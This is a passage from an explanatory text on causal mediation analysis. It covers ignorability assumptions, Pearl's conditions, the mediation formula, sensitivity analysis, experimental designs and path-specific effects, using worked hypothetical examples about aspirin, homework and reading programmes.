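The first equality holds because, under treatment ignorability, Y(1, m) is independent of treatment given M(0) and C. The second follows from mediator ignorability with a = 0 and a' = 1, and the third from treatment ignorability again. The first step works only because treatment ignorability applies to the potential mediator and outcome jointly. Imai and colleagues mention an alternative by Petersen, Sinisi and van der Laan, who assumed independence for each separately and then needed a further assumption about the size of the direct effect.

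Imai and colleagues consider mediator ignorability easier to interpret than cross-world independence, because it means that the mediator is "effectively randomly assigned" given the treatment and covariates. But the phrase can mislead. If the organisers of a trial actually assigned aspirin doses at random in each arm, they would learn the average of Y(1, m) for every dose, but they could not see whether people with a high M(0) respond differently to the drug, because the assignment would override the patients' own choices. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser conclude that no experiment can enforce mediator ignorability and that researchers must rely on expert knowledge of the mechanism.

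In the structural equations, with the treatment and dose fixed, Y(1, m) varies between people only because of U_Y, and M(0) varies only because of U_M. Cross-world independence therefore follows if U_M and U_Y are independent at each level of C, as we supposed in the worked example. The experts would have to know that this condition holds, and it is disputed whether anyone could have good grounds for believing it.

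### Applying the formula

Suppose now that we know nothing about the model and have only the records of a randomised trial with 1,000 patients in each arm:

| Drug | Aspirin | Patients | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 800 | 80 |
| No | Yes | 200 | 60 |
| Yes | No | 300 | 60 |
| Yes | Yes | 700 | 560 |

If the assumptions hold without any covariates, we can fill in the missing outcome using the recovery rates of treated patients. Among them, 20% of those who took no aspirin recovered, as did 80% of those who took it. On the drug, the 800 untreated patients who took no aspirin would therefore have had 160 recoveries, and the 200 who took aspirin would also have had 160. The average of Y(1, M(0)) is 320 / 1,000 = 0.32.

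We can read E[Y(1)] = 0.62 and E[Y(0)] = 0.14 directly from the two arms, and swapping the roles of the arms gives 0.24 for the average of Y(0, M(1)). All four averages match those from the full model, so all the effects match, including the pure direct effect of 0.18 and the total indirect effect of 0.30.

When the mediator is either present or absent, Imai and colleagues show that we can multiply the effects along the path even without a linear model, as long as we specify which treatment group's effect of aspirin on recovery we use. Using the effect in the untreated group gives the pure indirect effect, and using the effect in the treated group gives the total indirect effect.

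With covariates, we repeat the calculation in each covariate group and average the results, weighting by each group's share of the population. If the pure direct effect were 20 points for mildly ill patients and 10 for severely ill ones, and 60% of patients were mildly ill, the overall effect would be 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 points.

Pearl's 2014 article applies the formula to a dispute about an educational programme. It reuses the figures from his enzyme trial, but the mediator is now doing more than three hours of homework a week, and the outcome is passing an exam. Critics might say that the programme only gets students to do more homework, which a cheaper scheme could also achieve. Teachers might reply that the curriculum itself improves results. The programme raises the pass rate by 46 percentage points in total. The formula gives a pure direct effect of 32 points and a pure indirect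 effect of 3.5, so a scheme that produced only the extra homework would raise the pass rate very little. The total indirect effect is 14 points, because homework helps students in the programme much more than it helps other students. These figures support the teachers, provided there is no confounding between homework and exam results.

### The four no-confounding conditions

Epidemiologists usually express the same requirements as four conditions about confounding. Pearl's programme provides examples of what could violate the first three, and the fourth example adapts his:

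| Condition, after adjusting for C | What could violate it |
|---|---|
| No confounding of treatment and outcome | Intelligent students are more likely to enrol, and they also score higher |
| No confounding of treatment and mediator | Better-off families seek out the programme, and their children have better facilities for homework |
| No confounding of mediator and outcome | Reading skill affects both homework and scores |
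| No mediator-outcome confounder that the treatment changes | The programme improves reading skill, which then affects both homework and scores |

Randomising enrolment would satisfy the two conditions about confounding of the treatment, which correspond to treatment ignorability. It would not guarantee the two about mediator-outcome confounders, which correspond to mediator ignorability.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook because researchers may have measured the confounder. Reading skill can go into C if the programme does not affect it. If the programme does, reading skill is a treatment-induced confounder, L, and the mediation formula no longer applies, however accurately researchers measured it.

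Other effects can be estimated under weaker assumptions. For the total effect, it is enough that nothing confounds the treatment with the mediator or the outcome. For the controlled direct effect, Pearl requires only that nothing confounds the joint effect of treatment and mediator on the outcome. Researchers therefore don't need the cross-world assumption to estimate what the programme would achieve with homework fixed at three hours for everyone.

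Pearl also warns about the phrase "no unmeasured confounders". Some authors use it to mean that no such variables exist, and others to mean that adjusting for measured variables is enough to neutralise them. The four conditions require only the second. For example, intelligence may influence both enrolment and scores, as long as the variables in C block its influence on one or the other.

### Are Pearl's conditions weaker in practice?

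Pearl argues in the 2014 article that sequential ignorability is stricter than necessary. His conditions require a set of covariates C that the treatment does not affect and that makes the potential mediators independent of the potential outcomes. At each level of C, researchers must also be able to identify two ordinary causal effects by any valid method: the effect of the treatment on the mediator, and the joint effect of treatment and mediator on the outcome. Sequential ignorability requires them to adjust for all confounding with a single set of covariates.

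The freedom to use any method can help when an important confounder is unmeasured. Suppose that unmeasured circumstances affect both whether students enrol and whether they have time for homework, so treatment ignorability fails. Suppose also that the programme increases homework only by convincing students that homework is important, and that a questionnaire records this belief. If nothing else confounds the belief with enrolment or homework, researchers can estimate the programme's effect on the belief, then the belief's effect on homework among students with the same enrolment status, and combine the two estimates. This technique, called front-door adjustment, identifies the effect of enrolment on homework even though the two are confounded.

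Being able to use different covariates for different relationships can also matter, because adjusting for a variable sometimes creates confounding. Suppose a test score depends on talent and on preparation at home, which are unrelated. Among students with the same score, the less talented must have prepared more. If talent also affects enrolment and preparation also affects homework, adjusting for the score produces an association between enrolment and homework that the programme did not cause. Pearl constructs models in which one covariate removes the confounding of treatment and mediator, another removes the confounding of treatment and outcome, and adjusting for both together brings confounding back. In such models his conditions identify the natural effects, but sequential ignorability does not.

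Imai, Keele and colleagues replied in the same journal, in *Comment on Pearl*, that the difference has little practical relevance for most psychologists and social scientists. They proved that the two sets of conditions are equivalent when researchers randomise the treatment, which is the usual setting for mediation analysis in psychology. They also considered observational studies in which the treatment is as good as random given one set of covariates and the mediator is as good as random given another. In that case, adjusting for both sets together still gives valid estimates.

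Imai and colleagues concede that Pearl's conditions work in some observational studies where theirs do not, but doubt that researchers would know enough to use them. A typical study measures many covariates, and nobody can be sure which of them confounds which relationship. The data can rule out some causal graphs in principle, but small samples and the large number of tests make the results unreliable. Imai and colleagues recommend estimating the effects under several plausible graphs, with different covariates for each, and reporting the range. Where the as-if-random assumption is credible, they advise adjusting for every measured covariate, since omitting a real confounder causes bias and including an irrelevant covariate does not.

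Pearl (2014), in *Reply to Commentary by Imai, Keele, Tingley, and Yamamoto*, agreed with most of this, including the result about randomised treatments. He rejected the advice on irrelevant covariates as circular. Whether the treatment and mediator are as good as random depends on which covariates we adjust for, so researchers cannot assume they are and then add covariates freely. He thought nobody could judge the assumption without drawing a graph.

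Pearl's conditions offer no advantage in a randomised trial. They can help in an observational study, but only if researchers know the causal graph in some detail, and Imai and colleagues are probably right that few do. As the test-score example shows, Pearl's objection to routinely adjusting for everything still stands. But his conditions do not relax the hardest requirements. Like those of Imai and colleagues, they require cross-world independence and do not permit adjustment for a confounder that the treatment changes.

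### Estimating the formula from a sample

Once the assumptions are in place, estimating the effects is a statistical problem. The aspirin trial needed only a table of counts. With a dozen covariates, most cells of such a table would contain few patients or none, so researchers use models to estimate the values for those cells.

One approach is to fit a regression model for the mediator given treatment and covariates and another for the outcome given treatment, mediator and covariates, then insert their predictions into the mediation formula. For a continuous mediator, Imai and colleagues simulate values for each person from the fitted mediator model, once with treatment and once without, predict the outcome for each value and average the differences. If both models are linear and there is no interaction, this gives the familiar product of coefficients.

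A correct parametric model needs less data than a simple table-based estimator to produce reliable confidence intervals. Imai and colleagues compared the two in simulations where sequential ignorability held by construction. With 50 people, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true pure indirect effect 82% of the time for the table-based estimator and 92% of the time for the model. With 500 people, the figures were 92% and 95%.

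Another approach is weighting, which needs no model of the outcome. We reweight the treated patients so that their aspirin use matches that of the untreated group. In the aspirin trial, 70% of treated patients take aspirin, compared with 20% of untreated patients. Each treated patient who takes aspirin therefore gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.7, and each who doesn't gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.3. The 560 recoveries with aspirin then count as 160, and the 60 without it also count as 160, which again gives 320 out of 1,000. If a mediator value is common without treatment but rare with it, a few treated patients get very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable. If the value never occurs with treatment, positivity fails because there are no treated patients with that value to reweight.

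When the analysis includes covariates, regression relies on correct models of the outcome and the mediator, while weighting relies on correct models of the mediator and the treatment. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser combine all three models in an estimator they call triply robust. In large samples it converges to the correct value if any two of the three models are correct, and researchers don't have to know which two.

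But all of these methods estimate the same quantity, the right-hand side of the mediation formula. Whether that quantity equals the average of Y(1, M(0)) depends on the assumptions, not on the choice of estimator.

The aspirin trial shows how far the mediation formula's answer can be from the true effect. Suppose the 700 treated patients who took aspirin include 200 who would have taken it anyway and 500 who took it only because of the drug. The 200 are chronically ill, and only 100 of them recover, while 460 of the other 500 do, which gives the 560 recoveries in the table. Now suppose the drug no longer affects aspirin use. The 200 chronically ill patients still take aspirin, and 100 recover. The other 800 take none, and if 20% of them recover on the drug alone, that adds 160. The true average of Y(1, M(0)) is then 260 / 1,000 = 0.26, and the pure direct effect is 12 points. The table of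 counts has not changed, so the mediation formula still gives 0.32 and a pure direct effect of 18 points, and a triply robust estimator would converge to the same wrong answer.

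## Why is randomising the treatment not enough?

In the aspirin trial, a coin flip decided who received the drug, but patients chose whether to take aspirin. Chronic illness influenced that choice and also slowed recovery, so it confounded the relationship between the mediator (aspirin use) and the outcome (recovery). As a result, the mediation formula gave the wrong answer.

### An indirect effect that does not exist

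Suppose a school randomly assigns half of its 2,000 students to an educational programme. It records who does more than three hours of homework a week and who later passes an exam. Half of the students in each arm read well, but nobody has measured this. Every good reader passes and every poor reader fails, whatever they do. The programme raises the share of students who do the homework from 10% to 50% among poor readers and from 50% to 90% among good readers, but neither the programme nor the homework affects anyone's result. The school's records would look like this:

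| Programme | Over three hours of homework | Students | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 700 | 250 | 36% |
| No | Yes | 300 | 250 | 83% |
| Yes | No | 300 | 50 | 17% |
| Yes | Yes | 700 | 450 | 64% |

Half of the students pass in each arm, so the estimated total effect is zero, which is correct. The mediation formula combines the pass rates in the programme with the homework habits outside it:

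E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.7 × 0.17 + 0.3 × 0.64 ≈ 0.31

The direct and indirect effects are both zero for every student, but this calculation gives a total indirect effect of 0.50 − 0.31 = +0.19 and a pure direct effect of 0.31 − 0.50 = −0.19. The school would conclude that the extra homework raises the pass rate by 19 percentage points and that something else in the programme lowers it by 19. It might then keep the homework and drop the rest.

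The false indirect effect arises because students who do the homework are more likely to be good readers. The false direct effect arises because the programme draws many poor readers into the homework group. Good readers make up 64% of that group in the programme and 83% outside it. Among students who do little homework, they make up 17% in the programme and 36% outside it. So at either level of homework, students in the programme do worse than those outside it. Randomisation balanced reading skill between the arms, but comparing students with the same amount of homework unbalances it again.

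A larger trial would give the same percentages. They could also come from a school where reading skill played no part, homework raised the pass rate by 48 points and the programme directly lowered it by 19, so nobody could tell from the records which school produced them. If the first school had tested reading before the programme began, it could have included the scores in C, and both estimates would have been zero.

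### The Klan rally experiment

The problem is common in psychology, where the mediator is often an attitude or emotion that researchers can measure but not assign. Imai and colleagues reanalysed a well-known example, an experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) on how a news story's framing affects political tolerance. Nelson and colleagues randomly assigned 136 students to watch one of two local newscasts, identical except for the last story, about a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. One version presented the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other as a threat to public order.

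The outcome was how far the students would tolerate the Klan's speeches and rallies, measured on seven-point scales. The proposed mediator was how important they considered public order, which the researchers measured with further survey questions. If we take the public order story as the treatment, the averages were:

| | Public order story (69 students) | Free speech story (67 students) | Difference (standard error) |
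|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of public order | 5.43 | 4.75 | 0.67 (0.30) |
| Tolerance for the Klan | 2.59 | 3.13 | −0.54 (0.34) |

Imai and colleagues used a linear model with no interaction and estimated an indirect effect of −0.51 (95% confidence interval −0.97 to −0.05). That is nearly all of the total effect of −0.54, whose interval includes zero. When they allowed for an interaction, the pure indirect effect was −0.57 and the total indirect effect was −0.45. Without the linear model, the total indirect effect was −0.37, and its interval included zero.

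These estimates assume that, among students who watched the same story, those who cared more about public order did not differ from the others in other ways that affect tolerance. Imai and colleagues doubt this, because political ideology could influence both concern about public order and tolerance. Conservatives tend to worry more about public order and, in some instances, are more sympathetic to groups like the Klan. Imai and colleagues also point out that another psychologist might expect people's opinion of the rally to change their general attitudes, rather than the reverse, in which case concern about public order would not be a mediator.

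### How strong would a confounder have to be?

Nobody can rule out every hidden confounder, but researchers can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong one would have to be to change their conclusion. Imai and colleagues' version uses the linear model without interaction, in which α is the treatment's effect on the mediator and γ is the mediator's effect on the outcome.

The sensitivity parameter ρ is the correlation between the unmeasured influences on the mediator (U_M) and those on the outcome (U_Y). Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. A hidden trait that raises both the mediator and the outcome makes ρ positive, and one that raises the mediator but lowers the outcome makes it negative. We cannot estimate ρ from the residuals of the two regressions, because least squares always makes the outcome residuals uncorrelated with the mediator, even when there is a confounder.

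We can, however, choose a value of ρ and calculate the indirect effect that goes with it. If we regress the outcome on the treatment alone, the error is V = γU_M + U_Y. In a randomised trial, the data give us α, the standard deviations σ_M and σ_V of U_M and V, and the correlation r between them. Two equations connect these to γ and to σ_Y, the standard deviation of U_Y:

- rσ_V = γσ_M + ρσ_Y
- σ_V²(1 − r²) = σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)

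The first comes from the covariance of V and U_M. Each side of the second is the variance that remains after we use U_M to predict V or U_Y. Solving for γ and multiplying by α gives:

**indirect effect = α × (σ_V / σ_M) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²))]**

At ρ = 0, this is the usual product of coefficients. The bracket shrinks to zero as ρ approaches r and changes sign beyond it. Researchers can therefore find the value of ρ at which the indirect effect is zero by regressing the mediator and the outcome separately on the treatment and correlating the residuals. As ρ approaches 1 or −1, the size of the indirect effect grows without limit, so randomisation and a linear model alone do not rule out any value.

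In the framing study, the estimated indirect effect is zero when ρ is −0.68. It is about −0.34 when ρ is −0.3, −0.19 when ρ is −0.5 and +0.63 when ρ is −0.9. Its confidence interval includes zero when ρ is between −0.79 and −0.49.

The square of ρ is the share of the unexplained variation in the mediator that the confounder accounts for, multiplied by the corresponding share for the outcome. To produce a ρ of −0.68, a single confounder would have to push the mediator and the outcome in opposite directions and explain, for example, 68% of the unexplained variation in each. Ideology would probably push them in the same direction, since conservatism may raise both concern for order and tolerance of the Klan. Correcting for it would make the estimated indirect effect more negative, so this objection does not threaten the study's conclusion. A feeling of being personally threatened by the Klan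 would be a more serious confounder if it made students value order more and tolerate the rally less.

Other findings are much more sensitive to confounding. *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire‐Related Changes* examines whether bushfires in Australia change the supply of doctors by causing people to move. For all three measures of fire exposure, the estimated indirect effect reaches zero at a ρ of about 0.10. A confounder that explained a tenth of the remaining variation in both migration and the supply of doctors would be enough to produce a ρ of that size.

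No agreed threshold separates robust results from fragile ones. *Lipidomics profiling and circulating triglyceride concentrations in sub-Saharan African individuals*, which uses the same method, acknowledges this and treats break-even values such as 0.5 as relatively robust. The homework example shows why any threshold is risky. Its break-even value of about 0.44 might look reassuring, but the true ρ is also 0.44 because the whole association between homework and results comes from reading skill. Judging whether a ρ of that size is plausible requires knowing what else might affect the mediator and the outcome.

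The analysis also covers only confounders that exist before the treatment, not those that the treatment changes. It assumes that the mediator affects the outcome and not the other way round. Imai and colleagues noted that errors in measuring the mediator are common in psychology, but left this problem for future work.

### Experiments that set the mediator

Randomising the mediator as well, so that people no longer choose their own mediator values, can still lead to the wrong sign for the indirect effect. One popular strategy uses one experiment to show that the treatment affects the mediator and another to show that the mediator affects the outcome. Imai (2022), in *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, gives an example in which both of these average effects are +0.2 but the indirect effect is −0.2.

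A group of ten students can produce these figures. The programme persuades two of them to do extra homework, and they lose so much sleep that they fail an exam they would otherwise have passed. Another four would pass only if they did extra homework, but the programme does not persuade them to do any. Neither the programme nor extra homework makes any difference to the remaining four. The programme increases the share doing extra homework by 20 percentage points. Assigning extra homework to everyone would raise the pass rate by 20 points, because four students would gain and two would lose. But the programme's effect through homework is to lower the pass rate by 20 points, because the two students it persuades both fail.

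*Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) proposes designs that study both links in the same people, or in random halves of one sample. It first shows that when the mediator and outcome are both yes-or-no variables, randomising the treatment alone can never rule out an average indirect effect of zero. With the school's records, its formula allows any total indirect effect from −50 to +50 percentage points.

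In the parallel design, researchers split the sample in half at random. In one half they randomise only the treatment, which gives the total effect. In the other they randomise the mediator as well, which gives the controlled direct effect at each mediator value. They then subtract the average controlled direct effect from the total effect.

The remainder equals the indirect effect only if treatment and mediator do not interact. In the aspirin example, the drug's direct effect was 10 points without aspirin and 50 with it. If the researchers assigned aspirin to half of the patients, the average direct effect would be 30 points. Subtracting this from the total effect of 48 leaves 18, which is neither the pure indirect effect of 10 nor the total indirect effect of 30.

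The interaction must be zero for each individual, not just on average. Imai and colleagues describe a population in which the treatment switches the mediator on for half of the people and off for the other half. In each case, the new value is the one that gives that person a good outcome under treatment. The interactions average zero, and the parallel design gives an estimate of zero for the indirect effect, but the true total indirect effect is 1, the largest possible value. Researchers can test whether the average interaction is zero, but not whether the interaction is zero for each person.

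Imai and colleagues suggest that the design might suit research on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The treatment is an unfair offer, the mediator is activity in a region at the front of the brain, and the outcome is whether the player rejects the offer. Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to change activity in this region. The players all wore the same apparatus and did not know whether it was stimulating them, which matters because the method of setting the mediator must not affect the outcome in any other way. But the stimulation affected responses to fair offers less than responses to unfair ones, so the assumption of no interaction probably fails.

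Even without that assumption, the second half of the sample narrows the range of possible answers. Imai and colleagues simulated a population based on an experiment in which a negative news story with a picture of a Latino immigrant increased anxiety and opposition to immigration. The true total indirect effect through anxiety in the simulation was 0.30. The bounds on this effect were −0.18 to 0.83 with an ordinary trial and 0.09 to 0.69 with the parallel design, so only the parallel design could show that it was positive. The pure indirect effect was close to zero, and neither design could determine its sign.

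In a crossover design, each person goes through both conditions. In the first period, researchers randomise the treatment and record the mediator and outcome. In the second, they switch each person's treatment and set the mediator to the value it had in the first period. In that second period, they observe Y(1, M(0)) for people who started untreated and Y(0, M(1)) for people who started treated. This resembles Robins and Richardson's procedure for a single patient, except that researchers cannot return anyone to their original state.

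The design permits interactions, but it requires that nothing carries over from the first period and that outcomes do not change over time for other reasons. It would fail if patients had recovered before the second period, or if survey respondents judged the second story by comparison with the first. To check for carry-over, researchers can leave the mediator alone for some people in the second period and compare their outcomes with those of people who had the same treatment first. This check does not show whether setting the mediator has side effects.

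Hiring experiments can avoid the carry-over problem. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers invented résumés with either typically white or typically African American names, and those with white names received more calls. Because the researchers chose the qualifications, they measured controlled direct effects, and the gap was larger for better-qualified applicants. Imai and colleagues suggest sending out the real résumés of African American applicants, both unchanged and with white-sounding names. This would keep each applicant's qualifications at their actual level and so measure the pure direct effect among these applicants. Sending the two versions to different, randomly matched employers would prevent carry-over.

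Researchers cannot set emotions as precisely as they can edit a résumé, so Imai and colleagues propose versions of both designs in which researchers only encourage a change in the mediator, for example by asking people to write about a frightening memory. The results then apply only to people whose anxiety responds to the encouragement. The designs also assume that the task does not lower anyone's anxiety, which is doubtful because writing about a fear can relieve it.

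### Do these designs answer the sceptics?

Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, see experiments on mediators as an improvement, because studies without them are likely to be biased. But they describe three problems that even experiments cannot overcome, and that arise mainly or only in mediation analysis.

Imai and colleagues accept much of this. They cite Bullock, Green and Ha when explaining why many experimentalists distrust mediator ignorability, and they agree that manipulating the mediator is not a general solution. But they argue that the new designs rely on assumptions that experimenters can make more plausible, for example by hiding the manipulation or leaving more time between periods. In an ordinary trial, researchers can only hope that participants have no hidden traits that affect both the mediator and the outcome.

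This defence is stronger for the crossover design than for the parallel one, because researchers can reduce carry-over by leaving a long gap between periods, but they cannot stop a drug from working better with aspirin, however carefully they run the trial. However, the crossover design suits only outcomes that can occur twice, which excludes death and most lasting cures. For the students' attitudes in the Klan study, researchers would have to rely on encouragement, which would give results for only some of the students.

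### How often do researchers check the assumptions?

Most published studies do not use these designs, so their conclusions depend on measuring the right confounders and on sensitivity analysis. *Assumptions Not Often Assessed or Satisfied in Published Mediation Analyses* (Stuart, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 206 articles in psychology and psychiatry. Only about 20% measured the treatment before the mediator and the mediator before the outcome. Without that order, it is hard to rule out that the outcome affected the supposed mediator.

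Studies discuss the assumptions explicitly even less often. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* covers a random sample of 50 health studies published between 2017 and 2019. Only 10% reported the assumptions behind their analysis, and 14% included a sensitivity analysis. In 64%, researchers measured the mediator and the outcome at the same time.

Randomised trials are not much better at addressing confounding between the mediator and outcome, which randomising the treatment does not remove. *Using Mediation Analysis to Understand How Treatments for Paediatric Pain Work* examines 53 mediation models from six studies, and all but one of the models used randomised data. Researchers adjusted for confounders of the mediator and outcome in only 21 models, and none of the six studies included a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounders.

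Newer, smaller reviews find similar gaps. *Mediators of the Pain–Depression Relationship in Adults with Chronic Pain* (2026) includes 34 studies, of which 32 used appropriate statistical methods but only 20 controlled for possible confounders. Six established that the mediator changed before the outcome, and two established that the exposure changed before the mediator.

*A systematic review of mediation analysis frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies of heart and metabolic disease in people with HIV. All nine adjusted for some confounders, but none stated the assumptions needed for identification. Seven listed unmeasured confounding as a limitation, and only two of those seven ran a sensitivity analysis. Free software for the ρ method has existed since 2010, so a lack of tools does not explain why so few studies ran one. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers,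 still urges methodologists to do more to spread the software and the knowledge of how to use it.

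## What goes wrong when the treatment also changes a confounder?

A reading test before the programme would have corrected the school's estimates only because the programme did not affect reading. If the programme includes reading lessons, a test taken beforehand cannot measure the improvement. Reading skill is then a treatment-induced confounder, L, and the causal graph gains three arrows: A → L, L → M and L → Y.

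*Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* (2026), for example, examines people whose hearts stopped outside hospital. The treatment is bystander CPR, and the mediator is whether the patient's circulation returns before they reach hospital. The heart's initial rhythm is a natural covariate to adjust for, but ambulance crews record it after compressions have begun, and the compressions may have changed it.

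Confounders that the treatment changes are especially common when the treatment is a broad social condition. *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* (2025) explains that research on health inequalities can rarely assume there are none, because socio-economic circumstances affect almost every part of life and therefore cause most confounders.

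### Leaving the confounder out or adjusting for it

Suppose the school randomises enrolment, and all the relationships are linear with no interactions. The programme raises reading skill by two points. It also adds one hour of homework and four marks by routes that do not involve reading. Each point of reading skill adds one hour of homework and five marks, and each hour of homework adds three marks. The programme then affects scores along four paths:

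| Path | Calculation | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| A → Y | 4 | 4 |
| A → M → Y | 1 × 3 | 3 |
| A → L → M → Y | 2 × 1 × 3 | 6 |
| A → L → Y | 2 × 5 | 10 |

The total effect is 23 marks. Nine of those marks come through homework, along the two paths that pass through M, and the other 14 are the direct effect.

If the school leaves reading skill out of its analysis, reading again confounds homework and scores. If reading accounts for half of the variation in homework within each arm, each extra hour goes with an extra half point of reading skill, which is worth 2.5 marks. The regression estimate is therefore 5.5 marks per hour instead of three. The programme adds three hours in all, so the estimated indirect effect is 16.5 marks, almost twice the true figure.

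If the school instead adjusts for reading skill as an ordinary covariate, it compares students who read equally well. Among them, the programme adds only one hour of homework, so the estimated indirect effect is three marks. The estimated direct effect is four marks. Neither estimate includes the 16 marks that the programme adds by improving reading.

The CPR study reports its rhythm-adjusted results as a lower bound on the benefit of CPR. This is reasonable if compressions help patients by changing their rhythm, because the adjustment then removes a benefit. If the change in rhythm did harm, adjusting for it would make CPR look better than it is. Adjustment can also create new confounding. In the test-score example, students who reached the same reading level without the lessons may be more talented than those who had them, and talent may raise their scores too.

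In this linear example, the school can get the right answer by leaving reading out when it estimates the programme's effect on homework (three hours) and including it when it estimates the effect of homework on scores (three marks per hour). The product is nine marks. This works only because homework and reading contribute additively to the score. If homework helped good readers more, we would have to know how much homework each student would do without the programme and how well the same student would read with it.

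### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

We can see what is missing by writing out the average of Y(1, M(0)). Let Y(1, l, m) be the outcome when a person gets the treatment and we set L to l and M to m. Let M(0, l') be the mediator when the person goes untreated and we set L to l'. If the unmeasured influences on L, M and Y are all independent of one another, then:

**E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ Σₗ Σₗ' E[Y(1, l, m)] × P(M(0, l') = m) × P(L(1) = l, L(0) = l')**

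The outcome depends on L(1), the value of L with the treatment, because the person is treated. The mediator depends on L(0), the value of L without the treatment, because it is set to its untreated value. An experiment that randomises A, L and M can measure both of these relationships. We also need the probability that the same person has L(1) = l and L(0) = l'. A trial that gives each person one treatment can measure how common each value of L is with and without the treatment, but not how often each pair of values occurs in the same person.

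The direct and indirect effects can depend on how L(0) and L(1) are matched within patients. Suppose an infection has two types, L = 0 and L = 1, and half of all patients have each. Doctors always give the medicine designed for the patient's type, so M = L. A patient recovers, Y = 1, exactly when the medicine matches the type. The treatment, A, is a drug for some other condition, and we compare two models of how it affects the infection. In the stable model, each patient's type with the drug, L(1), is the same as without it, L(0). In the switching model, the drug turns each type into the other, so L(1) is always the opposite of L(0).

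| Model | L(0) | L(1) | M(0) | Y(1, M(0)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switching | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Switching | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Y(1, M(0)) is a patient's outcome if we give them the drug along with the medicine they would have received without the drug. Every patient recovers in the stable model, where that medicine is still the right one, but none recover in the switching model, because the drug has made it the wrong one.

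No trial that gives each patient one treatment can reveal which model is true:

- If researchers assign only the drug, half of the patients in each arm have each type, the doctors choose the matching medicine and everyone recovers.
- If they assign the drug and the medicine, the medicine matches the type in half of the patients, and that half recovers.
- If they also set the type, recovery depends only on whether the type and the medicine match.

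Both models give these same results and the same records of L, M and Y for every patient. The total effect is zero in both models, since everyone recovers with or without the drug. The controlled direct effect is also zero for either medicine. But the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect are both zero in the stable model, and −1 and +1 in the switching model, so measuring L does not help to identify them.

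Researchers could distinguish between the models with a crossover trial, under its usual assumptions, because they would see the same patient's infection with and without the drug.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, prove the general result with a less extreme pair of models. In both, the treatment reduces the share of people with L = 1 from two thirds to one third. In one model it reverses L for everybody, and in the other it changes L for only one person in three. In both models, M equals L, and Y equals 1 if L or M is 1 or if a separate coin lands heads. The treatment affects Y only through L and M. Every experiment again gives the same results in both models, but the probability that Y(0, M(1)) equals 1 is 100% in the model where everybody's L reverses and 83% in the other.

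### Effects along chosen paths

The formula above fails because it requires L to have two values at once. Some other effects require only one value of L, and we can find them by defining each effect by the paths that carry it.

A path-specific effect is the effect carried along a chosen set of paths while all other paths keep their reference values. Pearl gave the definition in his 2001 paper, and Avin and colleagues state it in terms of arrows. We choose some of the arrows in the graph and change the treatment from 0 to 1. The change passes along the chosen arrows as usual. Each excluded arrow instead passes on the value that the variable at its tail would have had without the treatment. The pure direct effect is the special case in which we exclude only the arrow M → Y.

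Avin and colleagues proved that a path-specific effect is not identifiable, even from every possible experiment of the one-treatment-per-person kind, if the graph contains what they call a recanting witness. This is a variable R, other than the treatment, for which three things are true:

- a path of chosen arrows leads from the treatment to R
- a path of chosen arrows leads from R to the outcome
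- another path from R to the outcome contains an excluded arrow.

R is called a "recanting witness" because, like a witness who changes their story, it must have its treated value on one path to the outcome and its untreated value on another. If there is no such variable, and no unmeasured variable affects more than one variable in the graph, experiments identify the effect.

For the reading programme, the result divides the effects as follows:

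| What the effect covers | Paths | Identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reading nor homework | A → Y | Yes |
| Homework, with reading unchanged | A → M → Y | Yes |
| Everything that begins with better reading | A → L → Y and A → L → M → Y | Yes |
| Better reading, apart from homework | A → L → Y | No |
| Better reading, through homework | A → L → M → Y | No |
| Everything through homework | A → M → Y and A → L → M → Y | No |
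| Everything except homework | A → Y and A → L → Y | No |

The rows marked "No" are exactly those in which one of the paths leaving L is chosen and the other is excluded. We can produce every identifiable effect by sorting the three arrows that leave the treatment into chosen and excluded ones. Avin and colleagues show that, in general, every identifiable path-specific effect equals one in which we exclude only arrows that leave the treatment.

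For the effect along A → M → Y, reading keeps its untreated value everywhere, so we never need to know L(0) and L(1) for the same student. If there is no unmeasured confounding, the average outcome with only this path active is:

Σₗ Σₘ E[Y | A = 0, L = l, M = m] × P(M = m | A = 1, L = l) × P(L = l | A = 0)

Subtracting the untreated average, E[Y(0)], gives the effect. In the linear example, the effect is three marks, the same as the school's estimate after adjusting for reading skill. That estimate was correct, but only for how much the programme would raise scores through homework if it did not improve reading.

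Whether a mediator causes this problem depends on what else its causes affect. Avin and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which AZT, an AIDS drug, can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. Pneumonia, antibiotics, painkillers and AZT all affect survival directly, but headaches affect it only through the painkillers.

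Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because it must take its value with AZT when it affects survival directly, but its value without AZT when it determines the use of antibiotics. We can, however, answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. We can keep headaches at their untreated values throughout, and get the survival rates we need from an experiment that sets both AZT and headaches.

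### Several mediators in a row

Researchers often want to divide an effect among several mediators. If an earlier mediator affects both a later one and the outcome, it is a treatment-affected confounder, L, for the later one. The causal structure is the same whether a study is mainly interested in that variable or treats it as a nuisance.

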